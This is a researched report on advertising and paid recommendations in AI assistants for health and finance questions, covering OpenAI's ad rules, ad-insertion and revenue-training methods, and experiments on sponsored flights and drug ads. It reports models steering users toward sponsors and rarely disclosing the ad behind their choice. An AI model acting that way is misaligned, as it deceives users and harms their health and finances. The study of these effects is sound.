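# Advertising and paid recommendations in AI answers about health and money

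## How payment can enter an AI answer, and what a conflict of interest is

Several of the largest AI assistants, which are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose, now carry advertising. OpenAI first tested ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, in the United States, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Qiu and Mei (2026) surveyed the main assistants in May 2026 for *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* and found that Google and Microsoft also sold ads around AI answers, while Anthropic had promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of them. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), and many of them use it to compare products and decide what to buy.

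People also ask assistants which medicine to take and where to borrow money. In health and finance, some doctors, brokers, comparison websites and search engines have long taken money from the companies whose products they discuss or list. "Paid placement" is the general term for anything an assistant shows, ranks or recommends to a user because someone paid for it.

One user has type 2 diabetes and heart failure and asks which of several suitable drugs to take. Another is short of rent and asks where to borrow $500. A doctor might reasonably prescribe the first user either dapagliflozin or empagliflozin, for instance, since both lower blood sugar and reduce hospital admissions for heart failure. The answers to the rent question differ far more in quality. A payday lender that charges $15 per $100 for two weeks would collect $75 in fees, an annual rate of about 390%, while a landlord who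 agrees to wait two weeks may charge nothing.

### How an assistant builds an answer

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train the model in two broad stages, first to predict a very large body of existing writing, and then to favour the kind of response that people or other software have rated highly. The model can name drugs and lenders from this training alone.

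When a question arrives, the assistant's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the assistant and is normally hidden from the user. The software adds the conversation so far and, in some products, notes saved from earlier conversations. It may also run a search, rank the documents that match the question and copy the top-ranked ones into the context. Connected apps also supply text, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets the model choose a tool, such as a flight search, fill in a request and receive the reply as text. The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every candidate token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text.

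According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT chooses products using the question, the user's saved preferences, prices and descriptions from merchants and other suppliers, and any answer the model gave before it looked at search results.

All of this reaches the model as text, including any "sponsored" label, which the model may pass on to the user or leave out.

### Five points where payment can enter

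The easiest form of payment to see is a separate advertisement, which is labelled and shown beside or below the answer. ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the response. OpenAI states that a separate system selects them, partly by relevance to the conversation and partly by advertisers' bids, and that ChatGPT has no access to them by default. Advertisers pay by the thousand views or by the click. A user can end this separation by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement, which copies it into the context so that the model can answer questions about it. OpenAI states that advertisers have no influence over those answers either. If the separation holds, a lender's money cannot change the advice on borrowing $500. OpenAI still has a weaker financial interest, because it earns more from some conversations than from others.

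In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the model finishes its answer and software then places fixed, labelled advertisements between the passages, without changing any sentences. The advertisements appear in the middle of the answer, but the model does not write them, and the company can check their wording in advance.

Advertising text in the context works differently, because the model reads it before writing. In a simple version given in *PILA* (2026), a paper on inserting advertisements into answers, the model receives the user's question, an advertisement's text and a brand name, with an instruction to answer "while naturally incorporating the provided ad content". The result is an in-answer placement, a paid recommendation within the text the model writes.

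Payment can enter an answer even if the company running the assistant has not sold anything. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP connections in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 579 of them (0.57%). The true figure is probably higher, because they could not test another 159,724 connections that required a login. Of the 6,499 advertisements returned by test queries, only 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links had hidden destinations.

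A company can also tell the model to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with a flight-booking assistant. Their system prompt suggested that the model prioritise certain airlines, whose ticket sales earned the company a commission, but left it room to refuse. The model then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%, so the same instruction had very different effects depending on how developers had trained the model. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for particular brands cannot explain the results.

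Paid ranking or commission in search results and apps acts earlier, by changing the options the model chooses from. Suppose a search returns five lenders for the person who needs $500, and an expensive lender has paid to be among them. The model may compare the five fairly and still give poor advice, because the cheapest lender ranked sixth and was left out. Qiu and Mei point out that the user would see nothing unusual in such an answer, and that outsiders rarely have access to the ranking scores that would expose it. The choice of app can narrow the options even more. If an assistant books through Expedia, the user never sees what Booking.com would have offered.

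Commissions are less clear-cut because they do not always change the result. Most of the advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues traced to the people running the connections were unlabelled affiliate links, which carry a code that earns a commission if the user buys. Some of those products might have appeared anyway, but the commission gives whoever ranks them a reason to prefer one over another.

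OpenAI has become less clear about whether partnerships influence its product results. On October 31, 2026, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* still described these results as "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". By December 5, OpenAI had removed the words about partnerships without explaining why on the page, but had kept the statement that the results are not ads. The edit does not show that partnerships now affect results. In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents pay for things on a user's behalf. OpenAI initially takes no cut of those purchases, according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), a secondhand account of a CNBC report.

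Training that rewards revenue puts the payment furthest from view. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, researchers at the Chinese retail group Alibaba, describe how to do it. The model drafts several answers to the same question. For each draft, a second program predicts how likely the user is to click on each advertiser's product, and the score is:

score = sum over advertisers of (bid × predicted chance of a click) − penalties for breaking the rules on inserting advertisements

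Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the top-scoring draft. If one drug maker bids $4 a click and has a 5% chance of getting one, its product adds 20 cents to a draft's score. A rival that bids $2 and has an 8% chance adds 16 cents, so the draft featuring the higher bidder scores higher, other things being equal. The method also discourages the model from changing much from its original behaviour, which protects the general quality of the writing. But the score reflects whether a drug suits the patient only so far as patients click on what suits them.

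In *AdSteer*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on without changing the model itself. When the model begins a sponsored brand name, the add-on raises the probability of the tokens that would complete it. A boost of size b multiplies a token's probability relative to other tokens by e^b, or about 2.7 for a boost of 1. The training rewards the add-on for the commercial value of the brand names that appear and for how naturally they fit, and penalizes it for distorting the model's usual output.

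Much of this remains theoretical. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that auctions space inside the text of an answer, and the advertisements they found on the large assistants were labelled and kept separate from the answer. But companies need not publish hidden instructions or ranking scores, so the lack of documents is only moderate evidence that nobody uses them.

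### Influence that nobody sold

Companies also write web pages that they hope AI systems will cite, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Qiu and Mei cite research in which adding quotations, citations and statistics raised a source's visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%. If the company running the assistant receives nothing for this, it has not sold placement, but the user may be served just as badly. Qiu and Mei also distinguish the case of a company that favours its own products. This involves no outside payment, and they regard it as a matter for competition law.

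Some cases are borderline. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reported on a study of 106,758 citations in which 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or other paid ties. The money went to the publisher of the page, not to the assistant's owner. The study's author sells article placements, so the figure needs some caution. Merchants can also send product data straight to OpenAI, which is not in itself a paid placement. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, reported that ChatGPT was drawing more of its picks from such feeds.

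A payment may or may not change an assistant's answer. Qiu and Mei define its effect as the probability that the assistant recommends a product with the commercial intervention, minus the probability without it, for the same user and question. A with-and-without test estimates this difference by asking a model the same question with and without the paid material and comparing the answers. If empagliflozin comes first in 40 of 100 answers without the material and in 65 of 100 with it, the estimated effect is 25 percentage points. A single answer proves little because a model's answers vary between runs. Outsiders also have difficulty running this test because they usually cannot switch off a company's system prompt or its ranking.

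### Conflicts, inducements and kinds of advice

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they gain from advice that may not be best for the person they advise. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict even when that company's drug is the right one. An inducement is a payment or benefit from a third party that may influence an adviser's recommendation. Steering means moving a user towards an option because it pays the intermediary more. With an AI assistant, the model produces the recommendation, but only the company earns money from it.

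An AI model can steer users in subtler ways than naming the sponsor's product. Wu and colleagues list several: it can interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor, describe one option in more positive language, leave out a flaw, not disclose the sponsorship, or send the user to a paid service for a task it could have done itself.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for another person's benefit. Doctors owe such duties to patients, and some financial advisers owe them to clients. An adviser's legal duties tend to increase as the help becomes more personal, so it matters which kind of help an assistant gives. Information is fact without a recommendation, such as how a payday loan works. General advice recommends something without considering one person's circumstances, such as trying a credit union before a payday lender. Personal advice takes those circumstances into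 account, as when an assistant picks a drug based on a user's kidney tests and insurance. A conversation can move from information to personal advice within a few messages as the user mentions an income, a due date or a diagnosis, and saved notes from earlier conversations may add other details.

### Why health and money are hard cases

A traveller who gets a poor flight recommendation can look up other fares in a minute. The person with diabetes can't easily check a drug recommendation, even afterwards. Heart failure can worsen on the right drug or hold steady on a worse one, so a single patient can learn very little from the outcome. Economists call services like this credence goods, because the buyer must take their quality on trust. The borrower will soon learn the fee but may never hear of the cheaper loan that the answer left out.

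Mistakes can also do serious harm. A badly chosen drug can put someone in hospital, and a borrower who cannot repay in two weeks may need a second loan to cover the first. Both may well be worried when they ask, soon after a diagnosis or a few days before the rent is due, and have little time to get a second opinion.

Qiu and Mei argue that in medicine, law and finance, even openly naming a product can distort a decision by changing which alternatives the user considers or which risks the answer omits. An answer can also mislead without naming a product, even if every sentence in it is true. In one of their examples, supplement makers pay for an answer about tiredness to focus on vitamin deficiency rather than lifestyle changes.

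They accept that commercial material can also help people. An advertisement might tell the person with diabetes about a type of drug that no doctor had mentioned, and if several drugs are suitable, the one with the biggest advertising budget may be a good choice. This is less reassuring for the borrower, because nobody earns a commission when an assistant suggests asking the landlord for two more weeks.

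## ChatGPT's rules for advertisements about health and money

In January 2026, OpenAI promised to keep advertisements in ChatGPT away from conversations about health. It narrowed that promise in April, and by November a US hospital was paying to promote heart care in ChatGPT. OpenAI now decides separately which companies may advertise and which conversations may carry advertisements. An approved lender, for example, may still be unable to advertise to someone who has just said they can't pay the rent.

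### How the rules changed

In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) not to show advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It did not name finance. OpenAI used the same wording in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) on February 9, when it began showing advertisements to adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the US.

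OpenAI published its first full advertising policy in March. The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists seven revisions since then, the latest on November 20. The most important one for health and money came in April, when OpenAI announced that conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice were "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default".

Some of these conversations remained closed to advertisers. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared the policy with a copy saved in April and found that OpenAI had also added "personal health conversations" to the contexts it excludes. This narrowed the exclusion from health in general to a person's own health. OpenAI's help page now rules out advertisements near "personal health", where the January announcement had simply "health". Taya Christianson, an OpenAI spokesperson, told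 Marketing Brew that general questions about exercise or diet might carry advertisements, and that broad financial questions might carry them for budgeting or financial education tools.

OpenAI allowed more financial companies to advertise in ChatGPT in May. In July it specified which health and finance products it would accept. *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, a blog post by the marketing agency TechWyse, dates that change to July 15. OpenAI began accepting advertisements for US legal services in August. In September it clarified its right to decline advertisements that conflict with its own business interests or competitive position. The November revision added detail about which conversations are excluded and how advertisers must behave.

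### Who may advertise

OpenAI approves health and finance advertisers case by case and may ask them for proof of a licence. Its November policy sorts their products as follows.

| | Open to approved US advertisers | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Health insurance; hospitals and urgent care; dentists; eye care and eyewear; medical tests; supplements; medical devices, wearables and apps for consumers; minimally invasive cosmetic procedures; disease awareness campaigns that do not argue for a policy | Unsafe or unapproved products; unsupported treatment claims; experimental treatments; invasive or high-risk procedures; adult sexual health services; products that prey on body image, distress or vulnerable conditions |
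| Money | Personal loans; credit cards; mortgages; car loans and leasing; bank deposit accounts; payment services; insurance; brokerages and other investing services; financial planning; credit monitoring | Credit repair; debt settlement; debt assistance; alternative investments such as bullion |

Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare advertisements, and it prohibits financial ones unless it has approved them.

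Prescription drugs are in neither column, and OpenAI restricts all regulated medical products by default, so they are excluded for now. Marketing Brew reported that drug brands could not yet advertise in June, but that the advertising agency Havas was "pushing" OpenAI to admit them and one of its managing partners thought OpenAI eventually would. The listed categories therefore give the maker of dapagliflozin no way to advertise the drug by name. It might instead propose a campaign about the symptoms of heart failure that names no drug, which US drug law regulates less strictly. OpenAI could still refuse, since a company whose main business falls in a restricted category may be ineligible.

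The list is less protective for the person who needs $500. OpenAI accepts advertisements for personal loans and does not mention payday loans, so a payday lender could argue that it qualifies. Some cheaper sources of help cannot advertise. OpenAI currently refuses advertisements from government bodies, including those with information about government services, so a city could not advertise its emergency rent fund. The ban on "debt assistance services" may also exclude non-profit credit counsellors, although OpenAI probably meant it for commercial debt firms.

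Companies that collect loan applications and pass them to lenders must also tell users prominently, before asking for any personal details, that another business will provide the loan.

Companies selling weight loss and wellness products already advertise in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of a company release, names WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose. A measurement firm calculated that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer attributed to ChatGPT advertisements than its average for paid search. Attribution doesn't prove that the advertisement caused the purchase, but figures like this will attract other health companies.

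### Which conversations may carry an advertisement

OpenAI excludes conversations from advertising if they concern a "sensitive health condition" of the user, a relative or a close friend, or if they reveal a real person's serious instability, such as housing instability, a serious health condition or "serious financial hardship". It considers the subject, whether it is central to the discussion, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A conversation that mentions illness only in passing may still be eligible for ads. Presenting a question as educational or fictional does not automatically make it eligible.

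The table applies these rules to six questions. The results are inferences from the wording, not decisions by OpenAI.

| Question | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I have type 2 diabetes and heart failure. Which of these drugs should I take? | No advertisement | The user discloses a serious condition and asks about treating it |
| I'm short of rent. Where can I borrow $500? | Unclear, probably none | One missed payment may or may not count as serious hardship or housing instability |
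| Which drugs treat type 2 diabetes? | Advertisement possible | The user mentions nobody's condition |
| How do fixed and variable mortgages differ? | Advertisement possible | The question is general and reveals no hardship |
| My dad's blood pressure is a bit high. Which home monitor should he buy? | Unclear | The condition belongs to a relative, but it is mild and common, and may not count as "sensitive" |
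| Which credit card is best for moving a $6,000 balance? | Unclear, probably possible | The user discloses a debt but no difficulty in repaying it |

A small change in phrasing can affect whether an advertisement appears. If the borrower asks only "Where can I borrow $500 until Friday?", the question doesn't reveal hardship, and an approved lender's advertisement could appear below the answer. The rule gives more protection to people who explain their circumstances than to those who ask briefly, even when they need the money equally badly.

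A user may also see an advertisement before mentioning their own health. Many people who ask which drugs treat type 2 diabetes have the disease. One of them might see an advertisement below the first answer and mention their kidney tests two messages later. The rule should then stop further advertisements.

OpenAI also does not specify in its published rules whether a diagnosis mentioned last month makes today's conversation sensitive. It may use past chats and saved memories to choose advertisements if a user leaves personalised advertising on, but otherwise uses only the current chat.

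Health advertisers have a strong reason to look for conversations just outside those where ads are excluded. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, November 24, 2026) reports that the healthcare marketing company WebMD Ignite has begun running ChatGPT campaigns for US health systems, which are groups of hospitals and clinics. The first is a cardiology campaign for an academic medical centre. WebMD Ignite plans the campaigns and tests different wordings, locations and types of conversation, but only OpenAI decides who may advertise, which advertisements to approve and where to show them.

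The hospital cannot advertise to a user who has just disclosed heart failure. It has to find conversations about hearts in which nobody has mentioned a heart problem, such as a question about heart rate during exercise. Some people who ask that question will have heart disease, and the hospital may most want to reach them. The advertisement could help those who need a cardiologist. But WebMD Ignite uses each hospital's growth priorities to plan campaigns, and these may not match a particular patient's needs.

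### Doubts about recognising sensitive conversations

OpenAI enforces its advertising rules mostly with automated systems, and people review some cases. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, so staff could check only a small share of the places where advertisements appear.

Even software that recognised 99% of conversations about a user's own illness would leave 10,000 in every million open to advertising. OpenAI acknowledges that "no review system is perfect" and describes how it investigates advertisements that break its rules, but it gives no error rate in the policy. Users can report an advertisement, though few would know that a hospital's advertisement below a question about their own chest pain might break a rule.

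OpenAI is also developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where advertisements appear, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. This adds some outside scrutiny, but such checks exist mainly to protect advertisers from embarrassing placements, and a lender may be happy to appear beside a question from someone who urgently needs a loan.

OpenAI does not define "sensitive" or "serious", so better software would not settle the borderline cases in the table. OpenAI also has a financial interest in how it judges them. TechWyse observed that the conversation with the most obvious commercial value may be the one that OpenAI must keep free of advertising. Qiu and Mei regard trust as a particular concern for AI assistants because people use them for high-stakes decisions and in more personal and open-ended ways than search engines or social media.

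Some advertisers are also wary. Amy Winger of the agency VML told Marketing Brew that financial clients were "curious with a big dose of caution". Winger worried that people might make major financial decisions too automatically.

### Whether advertisements influence answers

OpenAI states that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the design of the advertising system, which is the main support for this claim. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical codes and looks for matching advertisements. A language model then reads the chat and nominates candidates. The system checks them for relevance and compliance with the rules, and an auction decides which one appears and what the advertiser pays. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the advertisement.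 These steps run on separate models and code from the system that answers the user. The advertising system receives information from the conversation but does not pass the advertisement back to the model writing the answer.

Advertisers' bids affect which advertisement appears. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: the basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting bids of $3 to $5 a click. In such an auction, the system usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. For example, a lender that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.5, which beats a more relevant lender that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 and scores 2.4. The winner pays $4.80 for the click. When the test began in February, OpenAI described showing the most relevant advertisement first and did not mention bids.

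There is little independent evidence on the answers themselves. Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of advertisements in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT displayed advertisements below its answers, separate from the text. That supports OpenAI's account of the layout, but an answer could still favour a sponsor even if the advertisement is displayed separately.

Outsiders could partly test OpenAI's claim that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Users of the free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, so a researcher could ask the same health and loan questions many times with advertisements on and off. Matching answers would support the claim. But if OpenAI had trained the model to discuss products more readily with everyone, the change would appear in both settings and the test would not detect it.

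The "Ask ChatGPT" feature is a deliberate exception, since it puts the advertisement into the model's context. OpenAI's assurance that advertisers do not influence the reply can be true here only in the limited sense that the advertiser does not control the model, because the advertiser wrote some of the text in that context. The next section describes an experiment that tested how much such text matters by showing drug advertisements to twelve AI models.

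The effect could also outlast the conversation. If a user asks about an advertisement through "Ask ChatGPT" and has allowed the model to use chat history, the model can refer to that exchange in later chats. A person who asks about a lender's advertisement could therefore bring the lender into a later chat without intending to. Viewing or clicking on an advertisement alone adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI.

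In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on September 16, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents". A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reported that OpenAI labels this conversation and keeps it separate from the original chat and from ChatGPT's "independent answers". OpenAI was testing the feature with selected US advertisers.

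The label helps, but it may be less effective because users would move from ChatGPT to a sponsor's agent inside the same app, and both would answer follow-up questions fluently. If OpenAI opened the format to lenders, borrowers could describe their income and debts to an agent whose sponsor earns money when they borrow. The agent's replies would come close to personal advice from a party with a direct conflict of interest.

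### Advertisements from connected tools

Advertisements that reach the model through connected tools are rare. Of the 5,163 distinct advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues studied, the people running the tools had inserted 54.4%, and the source of another 41.7% was unknown. The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but only 10 connections mentioned one of them in their descriptions.

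The researchers also tested whether the tools chose advertisements to suit the question. They sent queries to 171 tools in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, and measured the overlap between the sets of advertisements that came back, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating the same query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42 on average, though it made no difference for 45% of the tools. Keeping the topic but changing the purpose, for instance by asking to buy something, lowered the overlap by 0.40.

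The tools did not adapt their disclosures in the same way. The researchers checked each advertisement for five things: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for choosing it, the commercial relationship, and a clear separation from unpaid results. They found that 42.2% of the advertisements had none of these. Ordinary blocking software would help little, because a widely used list of advertising addresses matched only 4.5% of the links.

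A loan comparison tool connected to ChatGPT could return lenders that pay its operator a commission. OpenAI's advertising policy covers only the advertisements OpenAI sells, so any limits on such a tool would have to come from its separate rules for apps.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose fixing missing labels by giving each result separate data fields that state whether it is sponsored, who paid, why the tool selected it and where its link leads. The assistant's software could then display these details beside the result, even if the model omitted them. This would rely on operators declaring their own payments honestly, although auditors could compare the declarations with the affiliate codes in the links. The study is better evidence of missing labels than of biased advice, because the researchers could not verify payments and an affiliate link does not necessarily change what a tool lists.

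### OpenAI's case for funding free access

OpenAI argues that running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, and that advertising lets it offer more to those who do not pay. This argument has some force in health and finance, because someone who cannot afford a subscription may also be unable to afford a financial adviser or an extra visit to the doctor, and a free assistant could be among the best sources of help they have. They can avoid advertisements without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation and deep research, a feature for longer investigations.

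OpenAI also reported in March that it had found no effect on its own measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. These results are little evidence of whether people made good decisions, because a borrower may trust ChatGPT as much as before and still click on an expensive loan.

Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was roughly $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for $100 billion a year by 2030.

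OpenAI could pursue that target with more users, countries and formats, and it still has unsold ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that it signed deals with two advertising technology companies in November to help fill that space. But companies in the competitive health and finance markets spend heavily to find customers, and OpenAI expects to accept more categories of ads over time. Growth on this scale would make it costly to keep excluding many health and finance ads.

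The need to fund free access is a reason for OpenAI to sell advertisements, but it could place them beside recipes and travel plans instead of below questions about diabetes drugs or loans. OpenAI has not disclosed in its announcements how much revenue health and finance questions bring in, so readers cannot judge from them whether it needs advertisements there.

### What other companies promise

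OpenAI's main competitors have made quite different choices. Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' official positions as of May 2026.

Google shows advertisements above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and, in some markets, within them. The advertisements come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Microsoft places advertisements below answers in its assistant, Copilot, and chooses them based on the whole conversation in that session. A short introduction, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice", explains how the advertisement relates to the conversation.

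Meta may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertisements across its other services, so a chat about running shoes could affect which advertisements someone sees on Instagram. Meta did not disclose any paid placement inside the chat in its official documents. Perplexity, an AI search company, lets US users buy products but states that advertisers cannot pay to have their products listed.

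Anthropic has made the broadest commitment. It has promised that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that those answers will not include product placements from other companies that users did not ask for. But Claude can connect to outside tools through MCP, so a tool operator's affiliate links could still reach the model even if Anthropic earns nothing from them.

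## Drug advertisements shown to twelve AI models

Drug makers cannot yet advertise prescription medicines in ChatGPT, but their advertising could still reach a model through a connected tool, a web page in search results or another company's assistant. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York and Harvard Medical School tested how a model responds after reading such an advertisement. Their paper, *Ad-verse Effects*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026.

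### How the experiment worked

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment on 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, each with a patient and a set of possible treatments. The researchers gave the models these cases either alone or immediately after a real drug advertisement. Nothing else changed, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the advertisement.

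The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) describes the main experiment in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*. The model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. The advertisement was clearly labelled as paid material and described the product without asking the model to recommend it. This makes the test milder than the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which the company's instructions suggested favouring a sponsor.

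The team collected 258,559 responses and recorded the drug chosen in each one and whether the choice agreed with clinical guidance. Each pairing of a model with a case had about 650 responses, so random variation between answers explains very little of the result. But there were only 33 cases, and other patients or advertisements might produce a larger or smaller effect.

Accounts of the funding differ. Shryock lists grants from the US National Institutes of Health, while Jeannot reports no funding and no declared conflicts of interest.

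### How far the advertisements moved the answers

The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. Jeannot reports a difference of 12.7 percentage points, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. Picking at random among four drugs would give 25%, so the models already slightly favoured the advertised drugs without the advertisements. The net increase equals about a fifth of the responses that chose another drug without the advertisement.

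The average combines very different results from different companies. Jeannot reports a rise of more than 20 points in all three Gemini models and of 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the test, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no net effect. The advertisements may still have influenced these models in individual cases, if a model favoured an advertised drug in some and avoided it in others, so that the effects cancelled out.

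The overall figure therefore depends on which models the researchers included, and it doesn't describe any single assistant well. They tested the versions available in February 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. The range suggests that developers can build a model that reads an advertisement without following it. A Claude model also did comparatively well in the flight experiment, though neither result shows what in the training made the difference.

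In only four of the 396 pairings of twelve models with 33 cases, the model never chose the advertised drug without the advertisement and always chose it with one. Two of the four involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

A small change in the model's probabilities may have been enough to cause a reversal like this. Suppose a model gives dapagliflozin a probability of 48% and a rival drug 52%, and the software always picks the more probable option. It will pick the rival every time. If the advertisement raises dapagliflozin to 55%, the software will pick dapagliflozin every time. Advertisers would gain most when a model gives competing drugs similar probabilities, which is likely when several drugs suit the patient about equally well.

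In part of the experiment, the models explained their choices in their own words. Only 29.9% of these explanations mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change. If the advertisement had come through a connected tool that the user could not see, about 70% of the explanations would have given the user no hint of it.

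A model can fail to mention an advertisement without having been influenced by it. Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention the advertisement in 44% of its answers, yet advertising had no net effect on it. A model could also mention an advertisement and still follow it, so disclosure and influence need separate measurements.

Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in the other answers, according to Jeannot. This gap probably overstates the copying, because anyone recommending dapagliflozin would give many of the same reasons as an honest advertisement. A better comparison would be with answers from models that chose the same drug without seeing the advertisement.

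Jeannot advises doctors to ask the model for alternatives, to ask why it recommends one drug over others, and to be suspicious of a recommendation with no clinical justification. Asking for alternatives is sensible, but asking for reasons is less likely to expose an advertisement, because the model may repeat clinical justifications from the advertisement.

### Why checking against guidelines misses the change

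Researchers often judge a model's medical advice by comparing it with clinical guidelines, which expert bodies write based on the available trials. This can catch a model that recommends something dangerous or useless. But guidelines for many conditions accept several drugs, and the comparison scores them all the same.

The figures below illustrate the problem. The first row follows the averages in the Mount Sinai study, and the rest are invented.

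| Answers out of 100 | Without the advertisement | With the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised drug, which guidelines accept | 35 | 48 |
| Other drugs that guidelines accept | 60 | 47 |
| Drugs that guidelines do not accept | 5 | 5 |
| Share that passes the guideline check | 95% | 95% |

Thirteen patients in a hundred would receive different advice without any change in the score. Reading the answers one at a time would not reveal the influence either, because each is medically sound. Only comparing answers given with and without the advertisements would reveal it. Omar told Shryock that the effect "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations". Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026) likewise began by noting that advertising can change the recommendation without any breach of guidelines.

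If two drugs are equally suitable, the choice has to depend on something else, and a patient may lose little if it depends on an advertisement. Doctors' choices can also depend on habit and personal preference.

Drugs that meet the same guideline can differ in price, side effects and insurance cover, which may matter a great deal to a patient. Doctors' habits vary, while an advertisement in a widely used assistant would push a very large number of conversations toward the same drug. The company with the most to spend would gain patients even if other drugs were cheaper or easier to tolerate. The Mount Sinai researchers did not measure costs, so the size of this harm is unknown.

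There is some reason to doubt that giving the model guidelines would solve the problem. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), a study of opioid prescribing, added two answer choices, "Medium (2 weeks)" and "None of the above", without changing the patient cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' accuracy on dosage fell by an average of 0.21 when they answered from memory and by 0.14 when they could look up guidelines. Guidelines thus reduced the models' sensitivity to a change that had nothing to do with the patient, but did not remove it. Some fall is unsurprising, because a longer list offers more ways to be wrong, and the experiment contained no advertising.

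The models in the Mount Sinai study chose from a list of four drugs, whereas a person at home usually asks an open question. An advertisement might have more effect on the answer to an open question, because it could add a drug that the model would not otherwise mention. It might have less effect if the model discusses several drugs without choosing one.

### What the result means for products in use

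In the Mount Sinai study, the advertisement was in the model's context. OpenAI says the model answering a ChatGPT user does not see the advertisement below the answer. If that separation works, the Mount Sinai result does not apply to an ordinary ChatGPT answer. The 12.7 points are not an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's current advertisements.

The experiment is closer to the exceptions. "Ask ChatGPT" puts an advertisement into the model's context, but the user knows about it and has chosen to discuss it. A connected tool is a closer match, because a user might look up the price of diabetes drugs and the tool might return a paid message along with the prices. Pouryousef and colleagues found that most such messages carry no sponsored label, while all the advertisements in the Mount Sinai study did. Unlabelled material might influence a model more, if a label leads the model to discount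 what follows, but this comparison does not show whether it does.

The main comparison was also between showing an advertisement and showing nothing, so it cannot separate the effect of promotional language from the effect of naming a drug just before the question. A plain encyclopedia entry on dapagliflozin might have changed some answers too. This makes little difference to the patient, since the advertiser has paid for the mention either way, but it affects which rules would help. If naming the drug is enough to change answers, rules that only tone down the wording of advertisements would achieve little.

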